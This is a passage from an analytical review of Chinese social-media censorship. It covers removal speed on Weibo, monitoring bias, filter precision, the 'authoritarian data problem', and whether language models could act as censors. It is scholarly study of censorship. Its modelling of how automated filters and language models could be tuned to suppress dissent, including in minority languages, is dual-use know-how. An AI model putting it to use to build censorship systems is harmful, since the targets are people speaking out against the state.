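According to the ABC's leaked files, platforms first scan every post with software. Uploaded videos that gain traction or match a sensitive pattern can then go through up to four levels of human checks. One internal memo to censors reads, "Delete first. Review later." According to the files, there is no permanent rule book because the government's instructions can change daily.

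Ryan and colleagues found the same arrangement in Baidu's products. Software sorts material into high-risk and standard queues, and people review satire, coded language and anything else that depends on context. The platform labels each decision with the rule applied and uses the results to retrain the software. A filter trained this way can change from week to week without anyone issuing a new list, so test results go out of date faster.

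Ryan and colleagues collected about 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, posted in 2025, to see what companies still wanted from people. Employers asked for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. Many also wanted reviewers to help improve the software by reporting its mistakes and any new slang. The most common salary range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), below the average in China's big cities.

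Ryan and colleagues conclude that software cannot yet replace this judgement. The advertisements are indirect evidence, because they show only what employers were willing to pay for, and language models have improved since. A company might also keep reviewers because it needs someone to answer to the regulator for mistakes. None of these documents gives the share of removals that software now makes without a person, so ASPI's finding that AI does "much of the work" can't be quantified.

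Censorship has still changed substantially since King and colleagues' 2013 experiment, when people made nearly all the decisions about which political posts to remove. Software now removes the obvious cases itself and chooses much of what human reviewers read, so its errors affect which posts disappear as well as how long posts wait for review.

Evidence from other countries is much thinner. Law cites a report by the research group InterSecLab, based on leaked material, on surveillance and censorship systems that China sells abroad. Software in these systems flags suspicious users or patterns of internet traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity. The division of labour is similar, but these systems monitor network traffic rather than posts. For the removal of posts, it is documented in this detail only in China.

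## How fast posts are removed

The sooner a platform deletes a post, the fewer people read it. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated illegal posts spreading among about 10,000 accounts, linked as in real Twitter data. When removal took a day on average, about 60 per cent fewer users saw any of the posts than with no removals. When it took less than nine hours, the reduction was roughly 95 per cent or more. These thresholds depend on how quickly users pass posts on, so they may not hold for Weibo.

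Researchers measure speed as time to removal, the interval between a post's submission and its deletion. They usually have to estimate it. Weibo gave outside programs the time a post was created but not the time it disappeared, so researchers had to keep checking and record when they first found it missing. If a post published at 9.00 is still up at 9.20 and gone at 9.40, it lasted between 20 and 40 minutes. Recording the later time overstates its life by up to 20 minutes, the gap between checks.

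### Weibo in the summer of 2012

The most detailed measurements come from *The Velocity of Censorship*, for which Zhu and colleagues checked the accounts of 3,567 often-censored Weibo users once a minute. Their method overstated how long a post stayed up by at most two minutes.

Of the posts that Weibo visibly censored, 5 per cent disappeared within eight minutes, almost 30 per cent within half an hour, 40 per cent within an hour and more than 90 per cent within a day. Posts were deleted most often between five and ten minutes after they went up. The abstract gives slightly different figures because it leaves out reposts, with nearly 30 per cent of deletions between five and 30 minutes after posting and nearly 90 per cent within a day. All these percentages are shares of roughly 107,000 censored posts, and most posts in the study stayed up.

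Some posts disappeared a month or more after publication. The program checked only each user's latest 50 posts, so it undercounted late deletions among people who posted a lot.

Many late deletions seem to have come from searches through old posts. In 2012 some users wrote "Celestial Empire", an old name for China, with a character that resembles the correct one but appears to combine the two characters for "bastard". On most days, censors deleted a few posts containing it. On 22 August they deleted 14 within minutes, some several weeks old, probably because someone had noticed the pun and searched for it. Censors also tended to delete a post's reposts along with it. In more than 82 per cent of repost chains, the deletion times had a standard deviation of under five minutes.

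Original posts with a picture lasted about a third less time before removal than those without, in a regression that controlled for how many friends and posts the author had. Users who had lost many posts also lost new ones sooner, which suggests that censors watched them more closely, though these users may also have shared other habits that drew attention.

### Differences by topic and hour

Zhu and colleagues also identified the leading topic among each day's deleted posts and measured how long Weibo took to respond, from the first post on the topic in their data to the start of heavy deletion. The response took 47 minutes for a group sex scandal, 49 minutes for the death toll from floods in Beijing, about seven hours for a discussion of freedom of speech, 33 hours for abuses of the one-child policy, and 22 days for stories about factories in Dalian that processed corpses.

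Political sensitivity doesn't explain this order. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the quickest responses mostly concerned subjects popular across all of Weibo, and suggested that the company had assigned more staff to them. They also considered that popular posts have more readers who might report them. The measure may also contribute, because heavy deletion can't begin until there are many posts to delete. The list covers four weeks, and the researchers picked out the times by hand.

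Deletions continued through the night, but posts deleted in the morning had been up longer than those deleted at other times. Zhu and colleagues think the censors were working through overnight posts while new ones arrived, and that they caught up by late morning or early afternoon. Such a backlog suggests that people did much of the deleting.

Weibo's censors could not have read every post. Weibo received about 70,000 posts a minute, and Zhu and colleagues calculated that even at 50 posts a minute per reader, the company would have needed 1,400 people reading at any moment, or 4,200 over three shifts. That pace is optimistic, since Batke and Edelson report that the search-engine reviewer Wang interviewed said front-line staff inspect more than 10,000 items a day. At that rate, Weibo would have needed about 10,000 readers each day. Zhu and colleagues concluded that software must have found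 many of the removed posts.

*Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo* (Navaki Arefi, Tschantz and colleagues, 2019) used data from about 120,000 users whom Weiboscope checked every 20 minutes between 2015 and 2018. In each of the 14 subjects studied, the median censored post lasted less than three hours. In the 2012 data, only 40 per cent of deletions came within the first hour, so the median was more than an hour. The two results are compatible, but they can't show whether Weibo got faster, because the studies followed different users and checked them at different intervals.

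### A race between monitor and censor

Early studies such as the 2013 survey of 1,382 sites depended on programs copying posts before human censors deleted them. Most removals timed by King and colleagues came within 24 hours of posting, which usually left their programs plenty of time.

If software does the deleting, the researchers can lose this race. Suppose a post has the same chance of being deleted at every moment, so that removal times follow an exponential distribution with rate *L*. The share of posts still up after a time *t* is then exp(−*Lt*), and the median removal time is 0.693/*L*. A monitor visits once every interval *D*, and posts appear at random moments between visits. The wait until the next visit is therefore equally likely to be anything from zero to *D*, and the monitor sees a post only if it survives that wait. Averaging exp(−*Lt*) over all the possible waits gives

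share of removed posts that the monitor sees = (1 − exp(−*LD*)) / (*LD*).

If the median removal takes ten minutes, the removal rate *L* is 0.0693 per minute. When the monitor visits once a minute (*D* = 1), *LD* is 0.0693 and the monitor records about 97 per cent of the posts that censors remove. If the median is two seconds, *LD* rises to 20.8 and the share falls to about 5 per cent.

The table also lists two longer visiting intervals. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism*, the 2025 study of Weibo's location labels, used data collected from visits every five minutes in the spring of 2022. Navaki Arefi and colleagues used Weiboscope data collected from visits every 20 minutes.

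| Median time to removal | Seen with visits every minute | Every 5 minutes | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 97% | 85% | 54% |
| 1 minute | 72% | 28% | 7% |
| 2 seconds | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |

Visiting users more often would catch more posts but require far more requests. When the median removal takes two seconds, a monitor would have to visit every user five times a second to see 97 per cent of posts. For 3,567 users that is almost 18,000 requests a second, compared with about 60 in 2012. Even at 60, Zhu and colleagues had to create fake accounts and spread their requests over roughly 300 connections through Tor, an anonymity network, to get round Weibo's limits.

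A monitor misses the posts that are removed fastest, so it undercounts removals and overestimates how long they take. Suppose a platform deletes 1,000 published posts. Software deletes 500 of them with a median time of two seconds, and people delete the other 500 with a median of three hours. A monitor that checks every minute detects about 24 of the first group and 499 of the second. It records about 523 removals with a median of nearly three hours, when the true median is about 20 seconds.

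If people had deleted all 1,000 posts, the monitor would have detected 998. A researcher watching the platform introduce the software would therefore see recorded removals fall by almost half and might conclude that censorship had eased. The same problem could affect the 2020 study of random Weibo accounts that found only eight censored posts, because visits 15 to 20 minutes apart would have missed most posts that Weibo deleted within a minute or two.

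Real removal times don't follow the exponential pattern exactly. Zhu and colleagues found that 30 per cent of deletions happened within half an hour, 40 per cent within an hour and just over 90 per cent within a day. An exponential rate that matches the first figure would predict 51 per cent within an hour and practically all within a day. Truong and colleagues found the same departure on European platforms, where the formula fitted short delays reasonably well but predicted too few long ones. The long delays barely affect the share of deleted posts that a monitor catches, which depends on how many disappear before its first visit.

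The 2012 data can't settle this completely. A monitor that checks once a minute misses about 20 two-second removals for each one it records. If all the deletions in the first eight minutes had been that fast, Zhu and colleagues would have missed about as many posts as they recorded. This is very unlikely, since deletions peaked at five to ten minutes, but a monitor provides little evidence about removals that take much less time than the gap between its checks.

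### What software does not speed up

Software can apply a rule almost immediately, but someone has to decide on the rule first. After the Beijing floods, Weibo users posted that 37 people had died. At 3.25 in the morning on 27 July 2012, Weibo began deleting posts that contained "37 people". Within five minutes it had removed 44 posts by different users, which people had been able to read for between two and five days.

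New forms of protest cause a similar delay. Law gives the example of people who held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid restrictions, and argues that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read. This applies more to keyword lists and stored pictures than to language models. A model instructed to flag posts about emergencies needs no update when a bridge collapses. But it can't determine whether officials will want the news deleted, left alone or promoted, and they may not have decided yet.

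Directives also keep changing. According to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, leaked industry files show that platforms can add new forbidden terms to their filters at any time. Censors discuss material they can't understand in a group chat, according to Liu Lipeng, the former Weibo censor, and software doesn't shorten that discussion.

Companies now check for some of the tricks that used to keep posts online. As late as 2015, posts that disguised words with homophones, which sound the same but use different characters, stayed online three times as long as similar posts without them, according to Batke and Edelson. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones.

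When software holds a post for a person to review, how soon it appears still depends on how fast that person works. In August 2012, Zhu and colleagues submitted a harmless string of letters containing "falun". Weibo told them to wait one or two minutes, but the post took more than five hours to appear.

A more cautious filter can make these waits longer. Suppose 20 reviewers can each check 10,000 posts a day. If the filter holds 180,000 posts a day, they can keep up. If the company lowers the threshold and the filter holds 250,000, the queue grows by 50,000 posts a day, and after one day a newly held post waits about six hours. The filter still decides at once, but final decisions take longer and longer unless the company hires more reviewers or lets the software reject posts by itself.

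### Claims of instant removal

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured removal times on Chinese platforms in minutes or seconds. The closest is *Temporal Analysis and User Characteristics of Internet Censorship on Sina Weibo* (Leberknight, 2025), which analysed 14,000 censored posts from August to November 2021 and counted their ages in days. In one period, 80 per cent of the deletions happened within 50 days of posting, while in another it took about 1,000 days to reach that share. This is consistent with censors searching through old posts, but it can't show how quickly software acts on new ones.

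The claim that AI removes posts instantly therefore rests mainly on descriptions of the systems and on anecdotes. Law writes that AI tools scan material "in real time" and shorten the time needed to enforce directives, but gives no measured times. Batke and Edelson quote a 2020 filing to American regulators in which the live-streaming company Huya used the same phrase. The phrase describes when the software checks a stream, but it is little evidence of how long a forbidden stream stays up if the software misses it or passes it to a person.

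Law also describes what happened after a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150 in September 2025. One WeChat user joked about immortality to a colleague, who never received the message. It showed on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone. The same thing happened when another user tried the phrase. These accounts suggest WeChat blocked the message before delivery, but don't show how soon after the broadcast it started blocking the phrase. On public platforms, discussion of the remark rose sharply before censors suppressed it.

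The evidence for pictures is somewhat better. In Citizen Lab's 2018 tests, the banned pictures that disappeared from WeChat Moments did so within a minute of being posted, but that result doesn't extend to new photographs or newly sensitive subjects.

In the European Union, researchers can measure removal times without having to find posts before they are removed, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a record of each removal, with the dates of publication and removal. Truong and colleagues used the 2024 records for content that platforms classed as illegal, and estimated average delays of 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook and 286 for YouTube. They add that most of the delay probably came before anyone noticed the post, since platforms reported usually acting within a day of a complaint. The platforms supply the dates themselves, and 2,949 of TikTok's records had the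 impossible publication date of 1 January 2000.

China has no public database of this kind. The Cyberspace Administration may have better figures from the system it commissioned in 2020 to test platforms' responses, but no results from it appear to be public.

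## How precisely machines choose what to remove

A filter that removes posts within a second can still remove the wrong ones. Selectivity is how closely removals match the posts the censor meant to remove. It depends on both recall, the share of those posts that the filter removes, and precision, the share of removed posts that the censor meant to remove. A filter that deleted every post on the site would have perfect recall but low precision if the censor meant to remove only a few.

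### Looking for rare posts

Targets are rare, so most of what even a good filter catches is not a target. Suppose users of a large platform write 100 million posts in a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100,000, are targets. A filter with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate catches 95,000 targets and 999,000 other posts, so its precision is about 9 per cent. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the filter as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 99 per cent of all posts correctly.

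The operator can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold. The table below assumes that the scores of targets and of other posts follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the rates above.

| False positive rate | Targets caught | Targets missed | Other posts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99,000 | 1,000 | 4,995,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
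| 0.1% | 81,000 | 19,000 | 99,900 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60,000 | 40,000 | 9,990 | 86% |

Lowering the threshold from the second row to the first removes 4,000 more targets but also almost four million more harmless posts, about 1,000 for each extra target. Raising it to the last row makes most removals correct but misses two in five targets. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves. A sarcastic post written entirely in official phrases may score lower than most harmless posts, so no sensible threshold would catch it.

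A second check can greatly improve precision. If the filter in the second row holds posts for human review instead of deleting them, people must read about 1.1 million posts a day. That takes about 110 reviewers reading 10,000 posts a day each, the pace described by the reviewer whom Wang interviewed, and ByteDance employs roughly 20,000. If the 110 remove 90 per cent of the held targets and 1 per cent of the held harmless posts, they delete 85,500 targets and about 10,000 other posts. Precision rises from 9 to about 90 per cent, while recall falls only to 86 per cent.

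This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. A reviewer with a few seconds per post may just agree with the software. Still, people can make up for a poor filter, as they did in King and colleagues' 2013 experiment.

The share of posts that are targets is also a guess, since nobody outside the platforms knows it. If it were 1 per cent, the same filter would have a precision of 49 per cent with no human help.

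### The authoritarian data problem

Recall of 95 per cent is a generous assumption when self-censorship leaves a classifier few forbidden posts to learn from. This is a version of an older problem, which *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces to Ronald Wintrobe's argument that repression can make a ruler less secure because people stop revealing their discontent. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* applies the idea to censorship software and uses the term "authoritarian data problem" to mean that the software performs worse as repression increases.

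Suppose that, before anyone was afraid, the phrase "stole our land" appeared in 900 posts accusing officials and in 100 harmless posts about landlords before the revolution. A classifier would learn that 90 per cent of posts with the phrase are forbidden. Then the accusers learn to avoid the phrase, and only nine of their posts still contain it, while the harmless posts continue as before. The forbidden share falls to 9 in 109, or 8 per cent, and the classifier learns that the phrase is nearly always harmless. If a county then seized so much land that thousands of villagers stopped being careful and used the phrase, the classifier would let their posts through.

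Collecting ten times as many posts from the same platform doesn't help, because 90 accusations in 1,090 posts is the same 8 per cent as 9 in 109. The share does rise if posts are added from a platform without censorship. For example, if a foreign platform supplies 500 accusations and 50 harmless uses, accusations make up 509 of 659 posts, or 77 per cent, which is still short of 90 per cent.

Yang tested the argument with a simulation. According to Cory Doctorow's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (Pluralistic, 2023), Yang started with 10 million Chinese social media posts from the beginning of the pandemic, before companies had to censor certain posts about it. He also obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell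 writes that the posts came from Weibo and that the company is unnamed. Yang used the model to work out which posts the company would flag. He then simulated users who withheld such posts or disguised their opinions, and examined how this affected a system that learned only from the remaining data.

The software's accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when users stopped censoring themselves and wrote in ways that were rare in the training data. Training on more Weibo posts barely improved accuracy, but training on Chinese-language Twitter posts helped.

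Commentators differ on how much the Twitter posts helped. Farrell writes that accuracy improved significantly. Law writes that in simulations of this technique, the added data did not offset the problem. Doctorow reports a significant improvement but a large remaining gap compared with a model trained on posts without self-censorship. These accounts are compatible if foreign data restore part of the lost accuracy. Yang's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), supports this reading. Yang writes that more data cannot easily fix the problem, but also concludes that "the existence of the free world can help boost AI's ability to censor".

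None of these accounts gives the size of any effect, so the experiment shows which way accuracy moves but not whether recall drops from 95 per cent to 90 or to 50. The experiment also measures accuracy against the company's own model, so if that model missed some kind of coded criticism, software that missed it too would have counted as correct.

Some Weibo users were also probably careful in their early pandemic posts, because they had lived with censorship of other subjects for a decade. These posts are the starting data, and Doctorow treats them as a better record of what people really thought than they are. The simulation therefore compares some self-censorship with more of it. If the relationship holds across the whole range, the loss relative to open speech would be larger than the loss Yang measured.

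A filter's precision can also rise during a crisis even as its accuracy falls. Suppose targets increase tenfold, to 1 million of the 100 million posts, and the filter's recall drops to 60 per cent because people are using unfamiliar language. It now catches 600,000 targets and 990,000 other posts, so its precision is 38 per cent, about four times what it was on a quiet day. But it misses 400,000 targets instead of 5,000, just when the state most wants them removed.

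### Collateral removals and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that no improvement in software will free a ruler from choosing between two kinds of mistake. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low threshold flags harmless people and posts and creates resentment, while a high one misses real opponents. Part of their argument is that real targets are rare, so even an accurate system can flag more harmless people and posts than real targets.

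They give two further reasons why better software won't solve the problem. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so a model trained on old slang keeps falling behind. The data also reach the ruler through people with reasons to distort them. Local officials may hide incidents to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant, and vendors overstate how reliable their products are.

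Anastasopoulos and Lian think the state can't leave the choice entirely to companies. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration has required major platforms to register details of recommendation systems that could influence public opinion, and to update the filings when the systems change. They take this as a sign that officials supervise the settings as well as the results. However, the rule covers software that recommends posts, and they don't cite a filing in which a company changed a removal threshold.

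The evidence offered for "threshold whiplash", cycles of tightening followed by sudden loosening, comes mostly from China's pandemic controls. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and red could confine someone to their home. The app put some people into quarantine by mistake, with no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger at such controls contributed to the blank-paper protests of November 2022, and on 7 December the government abandoned most restrictions.

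This is good evidence that arbitrary automated controls can provoke a backlash, but weak evidence about the removal of posts. The Henan case was deliberate abuse, which even a perfectly calibrated system would have allowed. The loosening also did not extend to speech. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities kept suppressing discussion of the protests and detained some of the protesters.

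Wrongly deleting a post does much less harm than wrongly quarantining a person, and the post's author may never find out. Anastasopoulos and Lian count filtering "content with predictable cues" among the tasks AI does well. Their argument applies most strongly to software that picks out dangerous people from a whole population. For posts, a platform can ease the dilemma with a second check that takes a few seconds.

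Chen's company checks posts more strictly around 4 June and the National Day holiday. This regular tightening and loosening is the closest thing to a cycle in post removal, but the company was not responding to a backlash.

Some evidence from 2022 also supports the other half of the dilemma, missing real threats. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that the movement against lockdowns grew over months despite extensive online censorship. This doesn't show that filters missed the relevant posts, because platforms might have removed most of them and people would still have been locked down near neighbours who were just as angry.

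### What a general language model already knows

There is a strong argument that the authoritarian data problem matters less for general language models. Yang's experiment, as Farrell and Doctorow describe it, varied the posts from which software learned to recognise forbidden speech. A general language model learns from text gathered all over the world, including Chinese writing that no Chinese censor could delete. Someone can then give it written rules, like the leaked instructions for sorting articles into 38 categories. Such a model might recognise the first accusation of land theft on a forum where nobody had dared to make one.

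A language model could also perform the second check. A platform could run a low-compute filter on all 100 million posts and the model on only the 1.1 million that the filter holds. If the model made no more mistakes than the reviewers in the example above, precision would reach 90 per cent without anyone reading a post.

No published test has measured how well a language model given written rules matches a Chinese platform's decisions, and the leaked files don't include error rates. The evidence is indirect and mixed.

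Yang's result with Twitter posts supports the reply, because it suggests that software can learn something useful about domestic dissent from foreign text. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, also conclude that data from democracies are valuable for repressive AI. Law suggests that Chinese people on Western platforms write plainly and avoid the puns and homophones used at home, so that censors can't collect examples of them.

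*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) illustrates how much the source of the text matters. It compared two programs that learned word associations, one from Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia subject to censorship, and one from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two programs linked democracy, freedom and collective action to very different adjectives. Anyone who builds a model from Chinese text will have more censored text available. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang puts Baidu Baike at over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia at 1.3 million.

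*Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a model may be unable to recognise the content it should control if its developers censored its training text, but the book does not test this. Developers could also avoid the problem by training the model on uncensored text and restricting its answers afterwards, which the book prefers.

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a program can learn to tell censored from uncensored text without training on deleted posts. Its program was a multilingual model trained further on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia articles. On news articles, it labelled 93 per cent of those from Chinese state media as censored and 87 per cent of those from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* as uncensored.

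Those figures are impressive for a program that had no examples of what a platform deletes, but they would make a poor filter. With the *Times* articles as targets, recall is 87 per cent and the false positive rate is 7 per cent. At those rates, if one post in 1,000 were a target, only about one in 80 flagged posts would be a real target. The test was also easier than a censor's job, because a program can tell the two sources apart by house style, and ordinary people complaining about their county don't write in either style.

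Studies of Weibo suggest that local examples still help. In *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, Ze, Hu and Prodani (2025) tried to predict deletions using posts from Weiboscope. Their best program was a model trained first on general text and then on the Weibo posts. Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020) studied only posts containing sensitive keywords, so a simple word list could not have separated the censored posts from the rest. Their program, trained on censored and uncensored Weibo posts, predicted censorship significantly better than non-experts, who had general knowledge but apparently lacked experience of what Weibo removes.

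The comparison with people is only suggestive, because today's language models know far more about Chinese politics than a casual reader does. Both studies also used posts that had been public for a while before they disappeared, so they provide little evidence about posts that filters block immediately, which may be the easiest for software to recognise.

### Languages with little text

The reply is weakest for languages with little training text anywhere. Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview, describes mainstream Chinese models as trained mainly on Mandarin because companies have little commercial reason to build AI for minority languages. State-funded institutions are trying to fill this gap with models that scan Tibetan and Uyghur text, audio and video for dissent, religious activity and cultural advocacy.

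One of them is a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing. According to Tibetan Review, its researchers collect internet data, including emojis, from regions where minorities live, and the laboratory says it has built large databases in more than ten minority languages. The effort to gather local posts suggests that text from the rest of the world isn't enough. But the posts it collects have the problem Yang described, because Tibetans and Uyghurs have at least as much reason to be careful online as anyone else in China.

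Language models seem to have made real but incomplete progress in Tibetan. Global Times' *China's first Tibetan-language LLM DeepZang upgraded for applications including grassroots governance* (2026) describes two obstacles, a long-standing lack of high-quality data and the language's many dialects. The Party-owned newspaper reports that the model has improved from "basically usable" to more accurate, but the article doesn't mention censorship or give error rates.

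The most recent evidence concerns the Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in the summer of 2026 and includes a duty to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) conclude that AI cannot yet fully enforce the law. The models they tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. Lopez and Ottinger also find that the state has made progress in collecting minority-language data, but that this isn't reaching the commercial models people use.

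Their test measures whether a model refuses a request, not whether it can recognise a forbidden post. A model that can write hate speech in Mongolian evidently knows some Mongolian, and it might catch Mongolian posts quite well if given written instructions. Its developers may just have trained it to refuse in Mandarin and neglected other languages. The result is therefore better evidence of neglect by companies than of a technical limit.

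Turkistan Times, summarising research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Chinese technology firms are recruiting staff who know minority languages, so they apparently still need people to choose what to remove. For now, precision probably varies a good deal by language. A filter may miss an angry post in Kazakh that it would catch in Mandarin, or a cautious company may hold back every post it can't read.

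### Over-removal as a choice

A company that holds everything it can't read isn't making a mistake in the ordinary sense. It has decided that harmless posts are cheap to lose. Let *p* be the probability that a post is forbidden, *L* the cost to the company of leaving a forbidden post up, and *H* the cost of removing a harmless one. Removing the post is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

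*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If leaving up a forbidden post harms a company 99 times as much as removing a harmless one, the company should remove any post with more than a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden. Most of the posts it removes could then be harmless, even with the software working as the company intended.

The same reasoning explains why a company might choose the first row of the earlier table over the second. Doing so catches about 1,000 more harmless posts for each extra target, which is worthwhile if missing one target is worse for the company than annoying 1,000 users. That is plausible when the law fines companies only for the posts they leave up, though reviewers' wages and the risk of losing users are reasons to catch fewer posts.

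Over-removal may also suit the state. Tony Zirui Yang (2025), in *Normalization of Censorship*, finds that censoring everyday, non-political content makes censorship seem normal and less severe, which reduces public resistance. Someone whose post about a celebrity disappears may be irritated, but also less inclined to read anything into the disappearance of a post about a protest. This doesn't mean officials plan it, since firms that fear fines would produce much the same effect on their own.

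A filter's mistakes and a company's deliberate choices often look identical from outside, because both remove harmless posts. The kind of post and the timing of removals can help to tell them apart. The filters that held posts praising the anti-corruption campaign in 2013 almost certainly did so by mistake, since neither officials nor companies had much reason to stop such praise. If a platform starts removing more harmless posts right after a regulator fines it, and the posts themselves haven't changed, the company has probably lowered its threshold for removal.

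Navaki Arefi and colleagues found that Weibo often censored posts about protests, and less often posts about subjects such as rainstorms, but did not remove everything on a sensitive subject. When a protest post stayed up, the filters may have missed it or the censors may have judged it acceptable.

A leaked directive can occasionally show what the state wanted removed, which gives auditors a standard they otherwise lack. The 2023 order about the band Slap exempted criticism of the band, so any platform that also deleted criticism went beyond the order. But an outsider could not be sure whether the platform's software was unable to tell criticism from praise or its managers had decided not to risk leaving the criticism up.

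## Whether users and observers notice the removal

To understand why a post was censored, a user has to notice that it is gone, attribute the loss to censorship and learn the reason. Many people never get past noticing. A villager who returns to a forum and finds his post about farmland missing may blame a broken website, the forum's owner or the county government. Even if he blames censors, he may not know what they objected to.

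Detectability, which is how likely a given observer is to notice a removal and attribute it to censorship, covers the first two steps:

detectability = P(notices the loss) × P(attributes it to censorship, having noticed)

Some people can notice a removal that others miss. Shen Maohua, an essayist who writes on WeChat as Wei Zhou, explained why in a 2022 essay that China Digital Times translated. WeChat let him choose up to 100 reader comments to show under each article, and he estimated that between a third and a half of those he chose later disappeared. Many readers assumed that he had deleted them. If half the people who lost a comment noticed, and a third of those blamed WeChat, only about 17 per cent of the people affected would have detected the censorship. Shen could see the losses from his own account, but only by going through all 100 comments on his phone.

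One WeChat account owner had good grounds for blaming the platform for missing comments. He had pinned or answered some of them, and their authors wrote to ask where they had gone. He also added a message board that WeChat's owner, Tencent, did not control, so WeChat's staff could not delete anything there. But he admits to deleting comments that might get his account into trouble, so the readers who blamed him were sometimes right.

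### Notices and review labels

A deletion notice is the easiest trace to find, because anyone who opens the post's address sees it. Readers can tell from it that somebody removed the post, but they may not learn who or why. In 2012, according to HRIC, Weibo told visitors that restricted content violated its community rules "or related policy statutes", a phrase that could cover an advertisement as well as an account of a riot.

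Some notices are more specific but still ambiguous. After a bus plunged into a river in Chongqing in 2018, news outlets wrongly blamed a woman driving on the wrong side of the road. Global Voices reports that WeChat's notices attributed the removal of these stories to their own publishers, while authorities had critical commentaries about the crash labelled illegal. The notice would be the same whether the publishers were correcting a mistake or an official had phoned them first.

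When WeChat closed the comments under one of Shen's essays, it told him it was acting on a "user complaint". Such a complaint may come from a government office. Batke and Edelson's *Meatspace* cites fieldwork by sociologists at the University of Macau, who found that local censorship offices have so little power over the platforms that their staff use the public "Report" button themselves. Shen's readers saw no notice, only a missing comments section, and one demanded to know why he was scared to open it.

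Notices about censored search results were once more common. Google displayed them when it launched its search engine in mainland China in 2006. A former Baidu executive recalled that the authorities "hated" this, but they thought Google was too valuable to expel, and Chinese search companies began to display their own notices. According to Batke and Edelson, this openness began to decline slowly when Google withdrew in 2010.

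An "under review" label is harder to interpret because the post may still appear. Only the author sees the label, and the platform may be checking for spam or working through a backlog. To test for censorship, a researcher can submit a harmless post of similar length from a similar account at the same time. If the harmless post appears in an hour and the other is still waiting after three days, something in the text probably caused the delay, not a general backlog, although a spam rule could have caused it as easily as a political one.

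### Pages that only some people can see

When there is no notice, a researcher can request the post's address while logged in, while logged out, and then from another network. If only the logged-out request fails, the site may require an account. Observers abroad often face this problem. A 2024 report that Batke and Edelson cite found that 75 per cent of Chinese social media apps had real-name registration for foreign users, which kept many of them from logging in. Requesting another post by the same author at the same time helps to rule out login requirements and site failures, but the author may still have deleted the missing post or made it private.

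Observers sometimes notice that a whole subject has disappeared before they notice that any single post has. In September 2026, people in China were posting about Sun Meihua, who supporters believed had been abducted. China Media Project found 345 posts about her on 9 September in a commercial monitoring database, but fewer than ten a day from 13 September. The fall alone is weak evidence of censorship, because people lose interest in most news within a week. The earlier posts had also become inaccessible, which is stronger evidence because a loss of interest does not make old posts disappear.

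Only the author can see a camouflaged post, so the author cannot detect the camouflage alone. Opening the post's address from a second account and comparing the two views can reveal it. Checking the second account's feed is not enough, because a missing post may only have ranked too low to appear there. For private messages, the equivalent test is to ask the recipient. Citizen Lab's 2017 study *We (Can't) Chat* tested WeChat and Weibo and found that both blocked material about the detention of more than 250 Chinese rights lawyers, colleagues, activists and relatives.

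A man who sent a joke on WeChat about Xi and Putin's talk of living to 150 got no explanation when it was not delivered. He could tell that something was wrong only by comparing his computer with his phone or asking his colleague. By contrast, Reuters made news when it withdrew its four-minute video of the broadcast conversation from worldwide circulation within days, according to Lingua Sinica's *A Short Lived Longevity Chat*.

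A synchronisation fault could also leave a message on one device and not another. Censorship is the better explanation because the second user got the same result, but both reports come from users of X, and Law mentions no harmless message sent for comparison. A stronger test would be to send ten messages in random order, five with the phrase and five without. If exactly five failed at random, the chance that they would be the five containing the phrase is 1 in 252.

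Even that result would leave the reason uncertain. The man used an ordinary Chinese expression for immortality from folk tales. WeChat may have been following an order about the broadcast, or its staff may have added the phrase to a list without waiting for an order.

### Posts that few people see

A platform can also leave a post in place but show it to fewer people by dropping it from recommendations or search results. The author, a logged-out visitor and a second account can all still find the post in its usual place. The only sign is a smaller audience, which can have many other causes.

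The test is to compare the views of many posts that differ only in the suspect feature. Suppose that the logarithm of a post's views follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a platform has halved the reach of one kind of post, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about

*n* = 15.7*σ*² / (ln 2)²

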